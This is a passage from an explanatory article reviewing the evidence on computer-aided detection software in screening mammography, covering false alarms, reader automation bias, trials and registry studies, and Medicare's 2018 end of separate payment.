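|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women recalled | 975 | 1,274 | +299 |
| Cancers found | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The estimate of 299 extra false alarms is much more reliable than that of two extra cancers. Radiologists had used CAD on only 7% of the mammograms in the study, or about 30,000. That number was ample for measuring false alarms, but those mammograms included only about 150 cancers, and the gain in sensitivity amounted to five or six of them.

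Fenton's group estimated that CAD led to 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional woman diagnosed with cancer, as NIH reported. That is more than eight times as many recalls per additional cancer as at Plano, and the estimate appears to assume that the gain in sensitivity was real. The number of cancers radiologists found barely rose, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 screens. Based on that increase, there would be closer to 600 false recalls per additional cancer, though this figure is very imprecise because the increase is so small.

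The type of cancer found changed more than the number of cancers. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a growth of cancer cells that has not spread beyond the milk duct. It often shows up as calcifications, which CAD marked better than masses. DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers found. Stephen Feig, the first author of the reply to Gur, considered this a benefit and said that most DCIS would progress to invasive disease. Fenton answered that many of these tumours may grow too slowly to be noticed in a woman's lifetime, and that regular screening might catch others in time without CAD. The study could not settle this because doctors do not leave DCIS untreated to see whether it progresses.

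### The objections to Fenton's study

Critics responded within days, some of them with a commercial interest. Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, told Ridley that virtually none of the conclusions were statistically significant. That claim was wrong for specificity, positive predictive value and biopsies, but fair for sensitivity and detection.

Smith and Stamatia Destounis, whose clinic had tested the software on missed cancers, also objected that the groups differed. Radiologists at the facilities with CAD had less experience with mammography, and the women at the other facilities were older, had denser breasts and came for screening less regularly. This weakens the comparison of ROC curves across all 43 facilities, even though the researchers adjusted for such differences. It matters much less for the fall in specificity, which Fenton measured within the same seven facilities.

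The objection about inexperience with CAD is harder to dismiss. Murray Rebner, a radiologist in Michigan, told Diagnostic Imaging that his more experienced colleagues quickly learned to ignore irrelevant prompts, while newer ones called those patients back. Fenton replied that the seven facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, that leaving out the first three months did not substantively change the results, and that he found no sign of the effects fading with time. He added that a learning period of 18 months would itself be important.

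But months of use are a poor measure of experience. According to Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, the radiologists in Fenton's study had used CAD on an average of only 821 mammograms each. At two to four false prompts per woman, each had seen roughly 1,600 to 3,300 false prompts. Even on the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, each had probably seen at most one prompt that revealed a cancer they had overlooked. Excluding the first three months could not show how they would have performed after 10,000 mammograms. However, a radiologist who reads 1,000 a year needs ten years to reach that number, so at many American clinics the learning period was close to normal practice.

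The study also used film and early versions of the software. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist, acknowledged this but still thought CAD's future was questionable. Fenton, Abraham and colleagues later tested the main objections on further cohorts in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), as did Lehman and colleagues, who used digital images.

Levman pointed out that Fenton's method understates any gain in sensitivity. A centre might find 800 cancers a year, while another 200 come to light within a year of a negative screen. Its measured sensitivity is then 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. If CAD helps the radiologists find 100 more cancers that would otherwise not have been detected until the next screen, measured sensitivity becomes 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. The centre finds 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity rises by only 1.8 points, because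 the earlier figure did not count those 100 cancers as misses. Counting them would have made the initial sensitivity 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%.

The arithmetic is right and applies to any study that counts misses for only a year. Levman recommends looking instead at the detection rate in the first round of screening with the new tool. Fenton's seven facilities were mostly still in their first or second year of CAD, and their detection rate rose by about 1%, so the study gives little support to CAD on this measure either. It included so few cancers, though, that it could have missed a 12.5% gain by chance.

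### Charlotte, 2008: nine experienced readers

Matthew Gromet, head of breast imaging at a large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, published a more favourable result in 2008. Unusually for the United States, his practice had double-read its screening mammograms until 2003, when it changed to single reading with CAD. The same nine radiologists did the first of the two readings on 112,413 mammograms and the single readings with CAD on another 118,808. They each read about 9,500 examinations a year, and their average experience with CAD was 13,201 mammograms, 16 times that of Fenton's readers. Yee gives these results:

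| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader, before CAD | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| With second reader, before CAD | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| Single reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Sensitivity with CAD was nine points higher than for the first reader alone, while the recall rate was only 0.4 points higher. The detection rate rose by just 2%, however, because there were fewer known cancers per 1,000 women in the years of CAD. Dividing the detection rate by the sensitivity gives about 4.6 for those years, compared with 5.1 for the years of double reading.

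The likely reason is that the second reader found cancers the first had overlooked, and each one lowered the first reader's measured sensitivity. After 2003 nobody read the images a second time, so an overlooked cancer counted only if it came to light before the end of follow-up. If the CAD years had also had 5.1 known cancers per 1,000, sensitivity with CAD would have been about 83%, less than two percentage points above the first reader's. Some of the difference could reflect real changes in the women screened, but the nine-point gain is almost certainly overstated.

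Gromet's recall figures are more useful because they show that experienced, busy radiologists could use CAD without a large rise in false alarms. This makes it less likely that Fenton's 299 per 10,000 would occur wherever the software is used.

### The British trial: replacing the second reader

Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led the only large randomised trial of this period, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Her group randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres in England to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a 1:1:28 ratio.

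AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) gives the trial's group sizes as 1,152, 1,182 and 28,723. The largest group gave the trial most of its statistical power, because readers examined each woman's images both by double reading and by single reading with CAD, so the researchers could compare the methods on the same cancers. The readers were 17 radiologists, two breast clinicians and eight radiographers trained to read films.

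Double reading found 199 of the 227 cancers in the large group, and single reading with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with single reading and CAD, so about 50 more women per 10,000 were recalled with CAD. Gilbert thought arbitration could keep recall low when a programme uses CAD.

The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but often not the same ones. The 227 cancers were those found by at least one method, so both methods must have found 170, double reading alone 29 and CAD alone 28. Each method missed about one in eight of these cancers. Data on cancers that both methods missed were not yet complete, so the sensitivities of 87.7% for double reading and 87.2% for CAD are too high, as the researchers acknowledged, though the difference between them should stay the same.

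Gilbert's trial and Fenton's study answered different questions, though readers at the time compared their results. Fenton asked what happens when a radiologist who already works alone gets CAD, while Gilbert asked whether CAD could replace a second reader. Gilbert's trial had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so it could not measure how many of the 198 cancers the software had helped to find.

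According to AuntMinnie, earlier research had shown that double reading increases detection by 4% to 14%. If that held in these centres, one unaided reader would have found roughly 175 to 191 of the cancers, and CAD would have added 7 to 23. This is encouraging for CAD, but the estimate depends on studies from elsewhere. The readers were also specialists in a programme that recalled fewer than 4% of women, whereas American radiologists recalled about 10% before they had any software. CAD could therefore replace a second reader in England and still mainly add false alarms in Colorado.

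### Pooled results, and what clinics did

In a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies of CAD in screening, CAD significantly increased recall but did not significantly improve detection, according to Lehman and colleagues. Karla Kerlikowske, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, used more favourable pooled estimates in a 2010 editorial. Health Imaging reports that, by those estimates, CAD would add 50 cancer diagnoses, 1,190 false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women for every 100,000 women. That is about 24 false alarms per added cancer diagnosis, a ratio far closer to the Plano study's than to Fenton's.

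Such averages depend heavily on the mix of sequential and before-and-after studies. Adding more studies of either kind makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the flaw in their design. Both summaries still showed an increase in false alarms.

After Fenton's study, insurers threatened to cut payment for CAD, and Yee describes panic among clinicians and developers. Fenton's group had calculated that using CAD at every American facility would add $550 million a year, or 18%, to the cost of screening mammography. In an editorial published with the study, the Boston radiologist Ferris Hall predicted that the study would not end the use of CAD in screening. In Medicare, CAD use rose from 60.5% of screening mammograms in the year before the study to 79.7% two years after it.

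## How prompts changed what radiologists reported

Prompts may lead radiologists to some cancers while the absence of a prompt leads them to miss others. If the two numbers are close, the detection rate hardly changes. Studies of ordinary clinics can't separate these effects because nobody knows how the radiologist would have read the same mammogram without the software. Several groups therefore had readers judge the same mammograms with and without prompts.

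### Following the software and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence that the user could have seen. Psychologists had studied it in simulated aviation tasks, in which students monitored a system with a computer's help. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because of a false prompt. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a radiologist passes over a visible cancer that the software didn't mark.

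Second-reader use should rule out errors of omission if radiologists follow the procedure. The ImageChecker's labelling relied on this. According to Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, the labelling stated that radiologists who used the device as instructed would be no more likely to miss lesions than in routine screening.

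Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct prompt. In the Plano study cited by Nover and colleagues, radiologists rejected 97.4% of prompts. A reader who has learned to dismiss nearly every prompt may well dismiss a correct one too. In *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity* (Barnes, 2009), a radiologist said that the software had marked many cancers in earlier years, but the reader had rejected the prompts as false. She added that experienced readers often decide before they see the prompts and find it hard to change their minds afterwards.

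A radiologist can distrust prompts and still rely on their absence. If the software marks nearly all suspicious areas and many others, a prompt is weak evidence of disease, but an unmarked image may seem safe.

### How much vigilance a reader can lose

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that 100 women have breast cancer and that a radiologist working alone would find 80 of the cancers. Suppose also that the software marks 80% of the cancers the radiologist would find and 80% of those the radiologist would miss.

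The software then marks 64 cancers that the radiologist would find anyway and 16 that the radiologist would miss. If the radiologist acts on half of those 16 prompts, eight more women get a diagnosis. The other 20 cancers have no prompt. Working alone, the radiologist would find 16 of them (80%), but with CAD this share may fall:

| Share of unmarked cancers found | Marked cancers found | Unmarked cancers found | Total |
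|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no loss) | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| 60% | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| 40% | 72 | 8 | 80 |

If the radiologist finds 60% of the cancers that CAD does not mark, half of the benefit disappears. At 40% there is no gain, because the radiologist finds eight more cancers with CAD but misses eight others.

When software misses fewer cancers, a radiologist who overlooks the unmarked ones also misses fewer. *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* (Batchelor, 2006) describes a practice where the software failed to mark 34 of 341 cancers, or 10%. If the software in the example marked 90% of cancers, the radiologist would find 81 even after missing every unmarked one.

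The assumption of independence overstates the benefit of prompts. Povyakalo and colleagues grouped 60 cancers by how many unaided readers had missed each one. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. If the software in the example still marked 80 cancers but only eight of the 20 that the radiologist misses, acting on half of those eight prompts would add four cancers instead of eight. The gain would disappear if the radiologist also missed four unmarked cancers that they would have found without the software.

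Whether CAD helps depends on how often readers act on a correct prompt for a cancer they would have missed, and on how many cancers they stop reporting because CAD did not mark them.

### Nineteen radiologists in Tuscany

Both quantities can be estimated from an experiment that Ciatto and colleagues published in 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*. Nineteen radiologists from the Tuscan screening programme read 120 mammograms that had all originally been passed as negative, including the 31 from women later diagnosed with cancer. They read the set first without CAD, then again one or two weeks later with the software's prompts printed on paper.

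With CAD, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the recall rate among healthy women rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Seventeen of the 19 radiologists found more cancers, and all 19 recalled more healthy women. The software marked something on 73 of the 89 healthy women's mammograms, so the radiologists had many chances to make errors of commission.

But the researchers counted a change only if a radiologist added a finding that the software had marked. If a radiologist reported a cancer in the first session and not in the second, the researchers still counted it as found with CAD, because they reasoned that CAD isn't supposed to make anyone drop a finding. The software did not mark 16 of the cancers. In 304 readings of these cancers, the radiologists reported suspicion 77 times without CAD and 31 times with it.

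The effect of the counting rule can be worked out from these figures, if each report of suspicion counts as finding the cancer:

| | Readings | Found without CAD | Found with CAD, additions only | Found with CAD, as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 marked cancers | 285 | 113 | 171 | at most 171 |
| 16 unmarked cancers | 304 | 77 | 77 | 31 |
| All | 589 | 190 | 248 | at most 202 |

If the second session's results had been taken as they stood, sensitivity would have been at most 34.3%, a gain of about two percentage points instead of ten. The table also shows that in 172 readings, the readers had missed a cancer that CAD marked correctly. With CAD, they picked up the cancer in 58 of those readings, or one in three.

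Some of these changes would have happened without any software, because radiologists don't always judge the same case the same way. But inconsistency alone should add suspicions as well as remove them, so it is unlikely to explain all of the fall from 77 to 31. That fall is better evidence that prompts led to omission errors than the published sensitivities are that prompts helped. A clinic that enforced second-reader use should miss fewer cancers this way.

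Ciatto and colleagues estimated that CAD would raise the sensitivity of the Florence programme by only about 0.9 percentage points, because most interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram.

### Cancers the software failed to mark

The most direct test of omission errors grew out of a British experiment in which Paul Taylor and colleagues asked 50 readers to judge 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker. They found no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues examined how the same readers behaved when the software was wrong. Taylor's set contained too few cancers that the software had got wrong, so Alberdi's team assembled a new set.

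The new set had 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had correctly marked only ten of the cancers. It had put prompts in the wrong place on 11 and no prompt at all on nine. Twenty of Taylor's readers judged the set with CAD and without being told that the software would do worse than before. Their sensitivity was only 52%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the prompts had misled the readers or the cancers were simply hard to see, so they gave the same cases without prompts to 19 other readers, who found 68%. The table shows the share of correct decisions:

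| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, with prompts | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, no prompts | 88% | 94% |

Six experienced readers then re-examined the cancers, knowing where they were. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the mammogram. With those six excluded, readers working unaided found 54% of the cancers that had no prompts, while readers using CAD found 33%, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

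The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The readers without CAD recalled more women in every category, including healthy women, so they may have been more willing to recall women to begin with. They also found nine percentage points more of the cancers that CAD marked correctly, though that difference could be due to chance. A greater willingness to recall could explain a gap of about that size for all cancers, but it does less to explain the 25-point gap for cancers with no prompts.

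Some readers didn't notice that the software had become worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found the prompts more useful than in the earlier experiment because fewer of them were distracting. There were fewer prompts partly because the software had missed so many cancers.

Stephen Taplin and colleagues at the Group Health Cooperative in Seattle found a smaller effect in the same direction (HealthDay, 2006). Patient Care gives the results for visible masses in women diagnosed with cancer within a year. For masses the software marked, radiologists' sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. For masses it did not mark, sensitivity fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it, so radiologists missed about one in five of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have found.

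Taken at face value, these figures are bad for CAD. A gain of 0.4 points on marked masses makes up for a loss of 7.3 points on unmarked ones only if there are about 18 marked masses for every unmarked one. To break even, the software would have to mark 95% of visible masses, and R2 claimed only 86%. But the gain is too small to measure reliably, so the true break-even point could be much lower. Radiologists also found the unmarked masses far harder even without CAD.

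### Looking less, or changing one's mind

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing prompt could lead a reader not to report a cancer. The reader may search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never see the lesion, or may see it, feel unsure, and take the absence of a prompt as a reason to call it benign. In the second case the reader is using CAD to judge lesions, although its makers intended it only to help find them.

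Taylor's data contain signs of this use. Readers made different recall decisions on the same case with and without CAD about 28% of the time, even though average performance stayed the same. Some of these changes were ordinary inconsistency, but when readers without CAD had been unsure about a healthy woman, their decisions with CAD shifted systematically towards clearing her. Alberdi and colleagues think the absence of prompts reassured them, correctly in these cases.

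*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* gives some evidence from the psychology laboratory that cues affect how people judge a mass after they have found it. In its first experiment, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had put a cue in the wrong place. The same laboratory did not find this effect in all its experiments. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe the broader pattern as over-reliance, in which people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when the software fails.

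It may be reasonable to feel reassured by an unmarked mammogram. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, ran the ImageChecker on old mammograms from two British centres. It put no prompt on 36% of the healthy women's mammograms and failed to mark the cancer in only 6% of the women whose cancer the original readers had found. In a clinic with 50 such cancers among 10,000 women, about 3,500 women would have unmarked mammograms. At most three of them would have one of these cancers, which is less than one in 1,000, compared with five in 1,000 among all the women.

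But radiologists had found these cancers without help. Among women diagnosed later, only 17% had a prompt at the site of the cancer on the earlier mammogram, mostly because there was little or nothing to see yet. An unmarked mammogram is therefore good evidence against an obvious cancer, which the radiologist would probably have noticed anyway. It is much weaker evidence against a subtle cancer, which is the kind a radiologist hesitating over a faint density needs to know about.

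### Prompts of different sizes

The study by Gilbert and colleagues is also relevant to errors of commission. Eight readers reread the old mammograms with a version of the ImageChecker that drew larger prompts where it found stronger evidence of cancer. The researchers had trained the readers on sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get them used to dismissing prompts.

The readers chose to recall 7% of healthy women who had a prompt and 2% of those who had none. They also recalled more women when the prompts were larger. Among healthy women with prompts on masses, they recalled 10% when the largest prompt was large and 5% when it was small. For calcification prompts the figures were 45% and 3%, but only 11 healthy women had a large one. Among women with cancer, readers recalled 94% of those with a large prompt on a mass and 71% of those with a small one.

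These are associations, so the prompts may not have caused any of the recalls. The software gives large prompts to spots that look suspicious, and those spots look suspicious to radiologists too. The readers had also noted their own findings before they turned the prompts on. Isolating the effect of prompt size would have required showing the same lesion with a large prompt to some readers and a small one to others.

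The study can't rule out errors of omission, because its readers never judged the same cases without CAD. They recalled 29 women whose cancers the software had not marked, and Gilbert and colleagues took this to show that missing prompts had not misled them. But nobody knows how many more of the 193 unmarked cancers they would have recalled without CAD.

### Weaker and stronger readers

If CAD helps some readers and harms others, its average effect can be zero. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed Taylor's data with this in mind. They measured each reader's skill without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A reader who finds 85% of cancers and clears 80% of healthy women scores 0.65, and one who recalls women at random scores zero. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without CAD. They fitted one statistical model to the decisions made with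 CAD and another to those made without it. Each model estimated the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, and the difference between the two estimates was the estimated effect of CAD.

CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but lowered the six strongest readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder ones by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Those six found about 40% of the hard cancers without CAD and about 26% with it, which is less than the 29% that the weaker readers found unaided.

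One explanation is that strong readers can find subtle cancers that the software fails to mark, and so have more to lose by deferring to it. The evidence is thin, because six readers and 15 cancers give only 90 decisions. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing where the effects were, so the results are less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. Regression to the mean is another risk, because the six readers were the best in one session, perhaps partly by luck, and could be expected to do a little worse in any other. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much because skill and sensitivity were only weakly related among their readers. They called the analysis exploratory, and it needs to be repeated on new readers with the groups fixed in advance.

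*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* compared readers by job title instead of measured skill. Seven breast radiologists and 13 trainees read 100 cases. Sensitivity rose by about three percentage points in both groups, from 81.1% to 84.3% among the breast radiologists and from 75.4% to 78.0% among the trainees.

Another experiment found no influence in either direction. Elodia Cole and colleagues (2014) used digital mammograms from DMIST, a large American trial. According to Health Imaging's *Evaluating CAD*, two groups, one of 14 radiologists and one of 15, each read 300 cases with and without one of two commercial products. With both products, the average area under the ROC curve went from 0.71 to 0.72, a difference that chance could explain, and the radiologists rarely changed their decisions. Lehman and colleagues describe the experiment as the largest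 recent reader study of digital mammography.

These radiologists probably mostly disregarded the prompts. Opposite effects could have cancelled out here too, but that is less likely, because prompts can't lead readers who rarely change their decisions to find or miss many more cancers. CAD can therefore cause automation bias, but some groups of readers seem to avoid the bias and get no benefit from the prompts.

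### Showing the result later, or on request

If readers mostly misjudge lesions they have already seen, it might help to show the software's assessment only when they ask for it. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) compared this interactive use with ordinary prompts. The researchers measured performance by the partial area under a variant of the ROC curve that also counts whether the reader points to the right place. The average was 0.57 both without help and with prompts, and 0.62 with interactive use.

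*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reached a different result with rare targets. Participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first and then always saw the cues than when they could choose whether to look at them. Searching first also worked better than seeing the cues from the start, without more false alarms. However, when the cue was correct, participants who searched first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% when they saw the cue from the start. These results support the order that the FDA required, though they also fit the complaint that readers who have made up their minds are hard to persuade.

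### From the test set to the clinic

All of these experiments on radiologists used a far higher proportion of cancer cases than a clinic sees, except the study of prompt size, which drew on a largely normal screening population. Readings of the same set with and without CAD can still be compared, because the proportion is the same in both. The experiments can therefore show that a missing prompt can change a decision, but they are much less useful for estimating how many women this affects.

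The software failed to mark two in three of the cancers in the set that Alberdi and colleagues assembled, but only one in ten in Batchelor's high-volume practice. If readers in that practice found 33% of the unmarked cancers instead of 54%, they would miss about two more of every 100 cancers. Fenton's study had about 150 cancers in its CAD readings, so the same loss would have been about three cancers, far too few to notice.

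Radiologists also behave differently in a test than in practice. The Tuscan radiologists recalled 17% of healthy women before they had any prompts, well above the roughly 10% usual in American clinics. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy on a test set was only weakly related to their accuracy in practice.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. Prompts are right more often in a test set, so readers may take them more seriously there than in a clinic, where hundreds of false prompts appear between useful ones. But in a clinic, readers could rely more on the absence of prompts. One in three unmarked cases in Alberdi's set had cancer, so readers had little reason to trust that an unmarked case was clear. In a clinic, nearly every unmarked mammogram belongs to a healthy woman, so readers would learn from daily experience to trust the absence of prompts.

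Evidence from practice has to come from large registries. Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists who worked both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity when they used it, as would be expected if they missed abnormalities that the software didn't mark. Researchers have since studied reliance on deep-learning detection software too.

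## The verdict on mammography CAD, 2011 to 2018

Fenton's 2007 study left room for doubt because only seven of its facilities used CAD, their radiologists had little practice with it, and the mammograms were on film. Two larger studies later addressed these objections. Both used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded group of American registries that link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses.

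### More film mammograms, 2011

Fenton and colleagues published the first of these studies in July 2011. It covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms of 684,956 women between 1998 and 2006, according to The Hospitalist's *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small*. Of the 90 facilities, 25 introduced CAD during the study and used it for an average of 28 months, compared with 18 months in the 2007 study. The 2011 study was partly a repeat of the 2007 study with more data, since the two overlapped in time and drew on the same consortium.

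Fenton's group reported its results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds with CAD divided by the odds without it, so a value of 1 means no difference. For specificity, the odds ratio was 0.87. If radiologists without CAD clear 90% of healthy women, the odds are 9, or nine women cleared for every one recalled. CAD would lower those odds to about 7.8 and specificity from 90% to 88.7%. Among 10,000 women, of whom 50 have cancer, that is about 130 extra false alarms, less than half the 299 implied by the 2007 results.

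The odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.06, a difference that chance could easily explain. An effect of that size, if real, would raise sensitivity only from 80% to about 81%, which would mean detecting half an extra cancer among the same 10,000 women.

The study also found no evidence for Gur and Nishikawa's argument that CAD finds cancers sooner without changing the number found each year. If they were right, more of the invasive cancers should have been small and at an early stage. The odds ratio was 0.97 for a diagnosis at stage I and 0.92 for a tumour of 15 mm or less, and neither differed significantly from 1. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that CAD also made no difference to whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes.

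Studies of Medicare patients gave mixed results on whether breast cancers were diagnosed at an earlier stage with CAD. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) describes two of them. In the study Fenton published in 2013, doctors diagnosed invasive cancers at earlier stages when radiologists had used CAD, but did not diagnose more of them. Killelea and colleagues compared 2001–2002 with 2008–2009 and found no clinically significant change in stage, although CAD had become much more common.

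Donald Berry, a biostatistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, doubted that earlier detection by CAD would save many lives even if it occurred. In an editorial excerpted by The Hospitalist, he argued that CAD brings diagnosis forward by at most a small fraction of the time a tumour takes to double in size, and that few cancers, if any, would spread in that interval. A difference in deaths would be hard to detect even in a large randomised trial, so a benefit is hard to prove or rule out. A woman whose cancer is missed at a yearly screen may wait a year for the next chance to find it, which is a long time if the tumour is growing fast.

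Defenders of CAD mostly objected to the age of the data. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* reports that Michael Linver, who had co-written the reply to Gur, accepted that the results reflected the technology of 1998 to 2006 but found it hard to believe that the average radiologist did not benefit from current products. Fenton's group acknowledged that scanning a film can add noise and make the software perform worse, but pointed to small studies in which CAD had similar effects on film and digital images. The group had also assumed that facilities used CAD on every mammogram once they had installed it. If they sometimes did not, the study would have understated the software's good and bad effects.

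### Digital mammograms, 2015

Lehman and colleagues answered the objection about film. Their study covered 625,625 digital screening mammograms of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009. At 66 facilities, 271 radiologists read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3,159 of the women within a year of screening and before the next screen. After statistical adjustment, the results were:

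| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the difference in DCIS was unlikely to be due to chance. As in Fenton's 2007 study, CAD seemed to shift the mix of detected cancers towards DCIS, which may never cause harm. If CAD had been catching cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, there should have been fewer interval cancers. There were slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance.

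The study was large enough to rule out a benefit as large as the Plano study's, where the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a cancer ran from 16% lower with CAD to 15% higher, so a gain of 5% or 10% remains possible. The interval for sensitivity ran from about seven percentage points lower with CAD to about one point higher.

Inexperience with CAD did not explain the result either. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and found no difference on any measure. They also compared ROC curves for the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer. Over the range of false-positive rates seen in these clinics, the average height of the curve was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

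Of the women screened with CAD, 73% had last had a mammogram a year earlier, compared with 58% of those screened without it. A longer gap gives a cancer more time to grow and become visible, which would make radiologists working without CAD look better. The researchers adjusted for this gap, but they had no record of breast density for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD and 14% of those read with it.

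Radiologists who used CAD did not raise more false alarms, a better result than earlier studies had suggested. The software may have improved, or radiologists may have become better at dismissing its prompts, but the study can't show which. Radiologists who used CAD also did not find more cancers.

### The same radiologists with and without CAD

A comparison between radiologists who use CAD and radiologists who don't may reflect differences in skill. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did, and 107 used it for some mammograms but not others, often because they worked at several sites. Lehman and colleagues therefore compared these 107 radiologists' readings with CAD to their own readings without it. Sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, while specificity was about the same.

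In a group of 50 women with cancer, such radiologists would miss about five cancers without CAD and about eight with it. The adjusted odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). If sensitivity without CAD is 89.6%, that interval corresponds to a loss of anywhere from 0.3 to 18 percentage points. The data therefore suggest harm, but its size is very uncertain.

Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reports that Constance Lehman, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, thought radiologists might rely too much on the software and ignore suspicious lesions it had not marked. That fits the reader experiments described above. But the paper calls for caution, because this was a subgroup analysis and the mammograms were not randomly assigned to the two methods. Radiologists may have used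 CAD more often on mammograms that were harder to read.

The 107 radiologists also read relatively few mammograms without CAD, 45,990 compared with 337,572 with it. Half of the radiologists used CAD on at least 93% of their mammograms. If cancer was as common in those 45,990 mammograms as in all the mammograms read without CAD, they included about 225 cancers, and the radiologists missed about 23 of them. At the sensitivity they had with CAD, the radiologists would have missed about 38. The result therefore depends on a difference of roughly 15 missed cancers, spread across many radiologists and clinics.

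The mammograms read without CAD might also have come from particular clinics or years. The researchers adjusted this comparison for the women's age, race or ethnicity, and time since their last mammogram, but not for the year of the examination. Levman objected that one year of follow-up understates the benefit of CAD, which could explain why a gain looks small but not why sensitivity fell.

The evidence is therefore strong that CAD brought no large benefit in ordinary American clinics, but only suggestive that it made these radiologists miss more cancers.

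### The end of separate payment

In 2005, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, said that more information was needed before anyone could draw conclusions about CAD's effect on readings. By 2012, radiologists were reading 83% of the consortium's screening mammograms digitally with CAD.

Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year. By their figures, American facilities performed about 38.8 million mammograms a year. If 80% were for screening and radiologists read 83% of those with CAD, they used it on about 26 million. At Medicare's payment of roughly $7 each, the total would be $180 million, and at the $20 that many private insurers paid, it would be $515 million. The estimate therefore implies an average payment of about $15.50 per mammogram read with CAD.

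Diana Miglioretti, the study's senior author, said $400 million was probably a gross underestimate because it assumed the Medicare payment, according to Group Health Research Institute. But $7 per mammogram would not produce so large a total, which suggests the figure was not based on that payment. Medicare itself spent only about $34 million on CAD for breast screening in 2008, Masud and colleagues report.

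In a commentary published with the study, Fenton asked Congress to withdraw the Medicare benefit it had created. AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD* quotes his broader argument that society should invest heavily in a new medical technology only after large studies "prove their real-world effectiveness and justify their costs". Medicare had instead paid for CAD based on early evidence, and the large studies came after most radiologists were already using it.

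Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2018, 11 years after Fenton's first study. Imaging Technology News (2022) reported the change in its coverage of an article by Joann Elmore, a co-author of Fenton's 2011 study, and Christoph Lee, a radiologist at the University of Washington. The fee for a mammogram now covers CAD, so a clinic earns the same whether or not it uses the software.

### Why better detection software did not mean better detection

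Researchers have offered several explanations for why CAD did not help and why clinics kept using it, and more than one of them can be true.

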